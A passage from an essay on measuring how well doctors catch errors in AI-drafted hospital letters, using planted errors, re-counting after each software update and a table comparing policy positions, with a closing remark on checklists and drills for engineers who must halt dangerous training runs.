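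Frequent updates make this difficult, however. The hospital has to start counting again after each one, and one month's planted errors are too few to show that it stays within its limit. A hospital whose tool changed every month would never plant enough at that rate. It could plant more errors in the first week after each update, or refuse each update until it had finished testing the previous one.

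| Position | What the hospital has to do | Harmful letters it can claim per month |
|---|---|---|
| Always require a procedure | Approve a document on checking drafts | 200 before approval, 10 after |
| Scale the demand to the harm | Write a procedure for serious errors and briefly justify the rest | 48 before the procedure, 10 after |
| Uncredited margin only | Add another safeguard that is enough without the doctors | 20 with the software, 200 without |
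| Measured results instead | Plant errors and keep counting after each update | 15 after four months |

The two figures of ten are the lowest in the table but also the least trustworthy, because they depend on a catch rate that nobody has measured. A hospital could combine the positions by writing a page on serious errors and crediting only the catch rate it measures.

Measurement works less well for actions that people rarely take. An engineer responsible for stopping dangerous training runs may face a real case once a year, which is too rarely for anyone to measure her performance or for her to form a habit. The surgical simulation suggests that a checklist would help her most in this situation, and drills would show whether she can use it in time.
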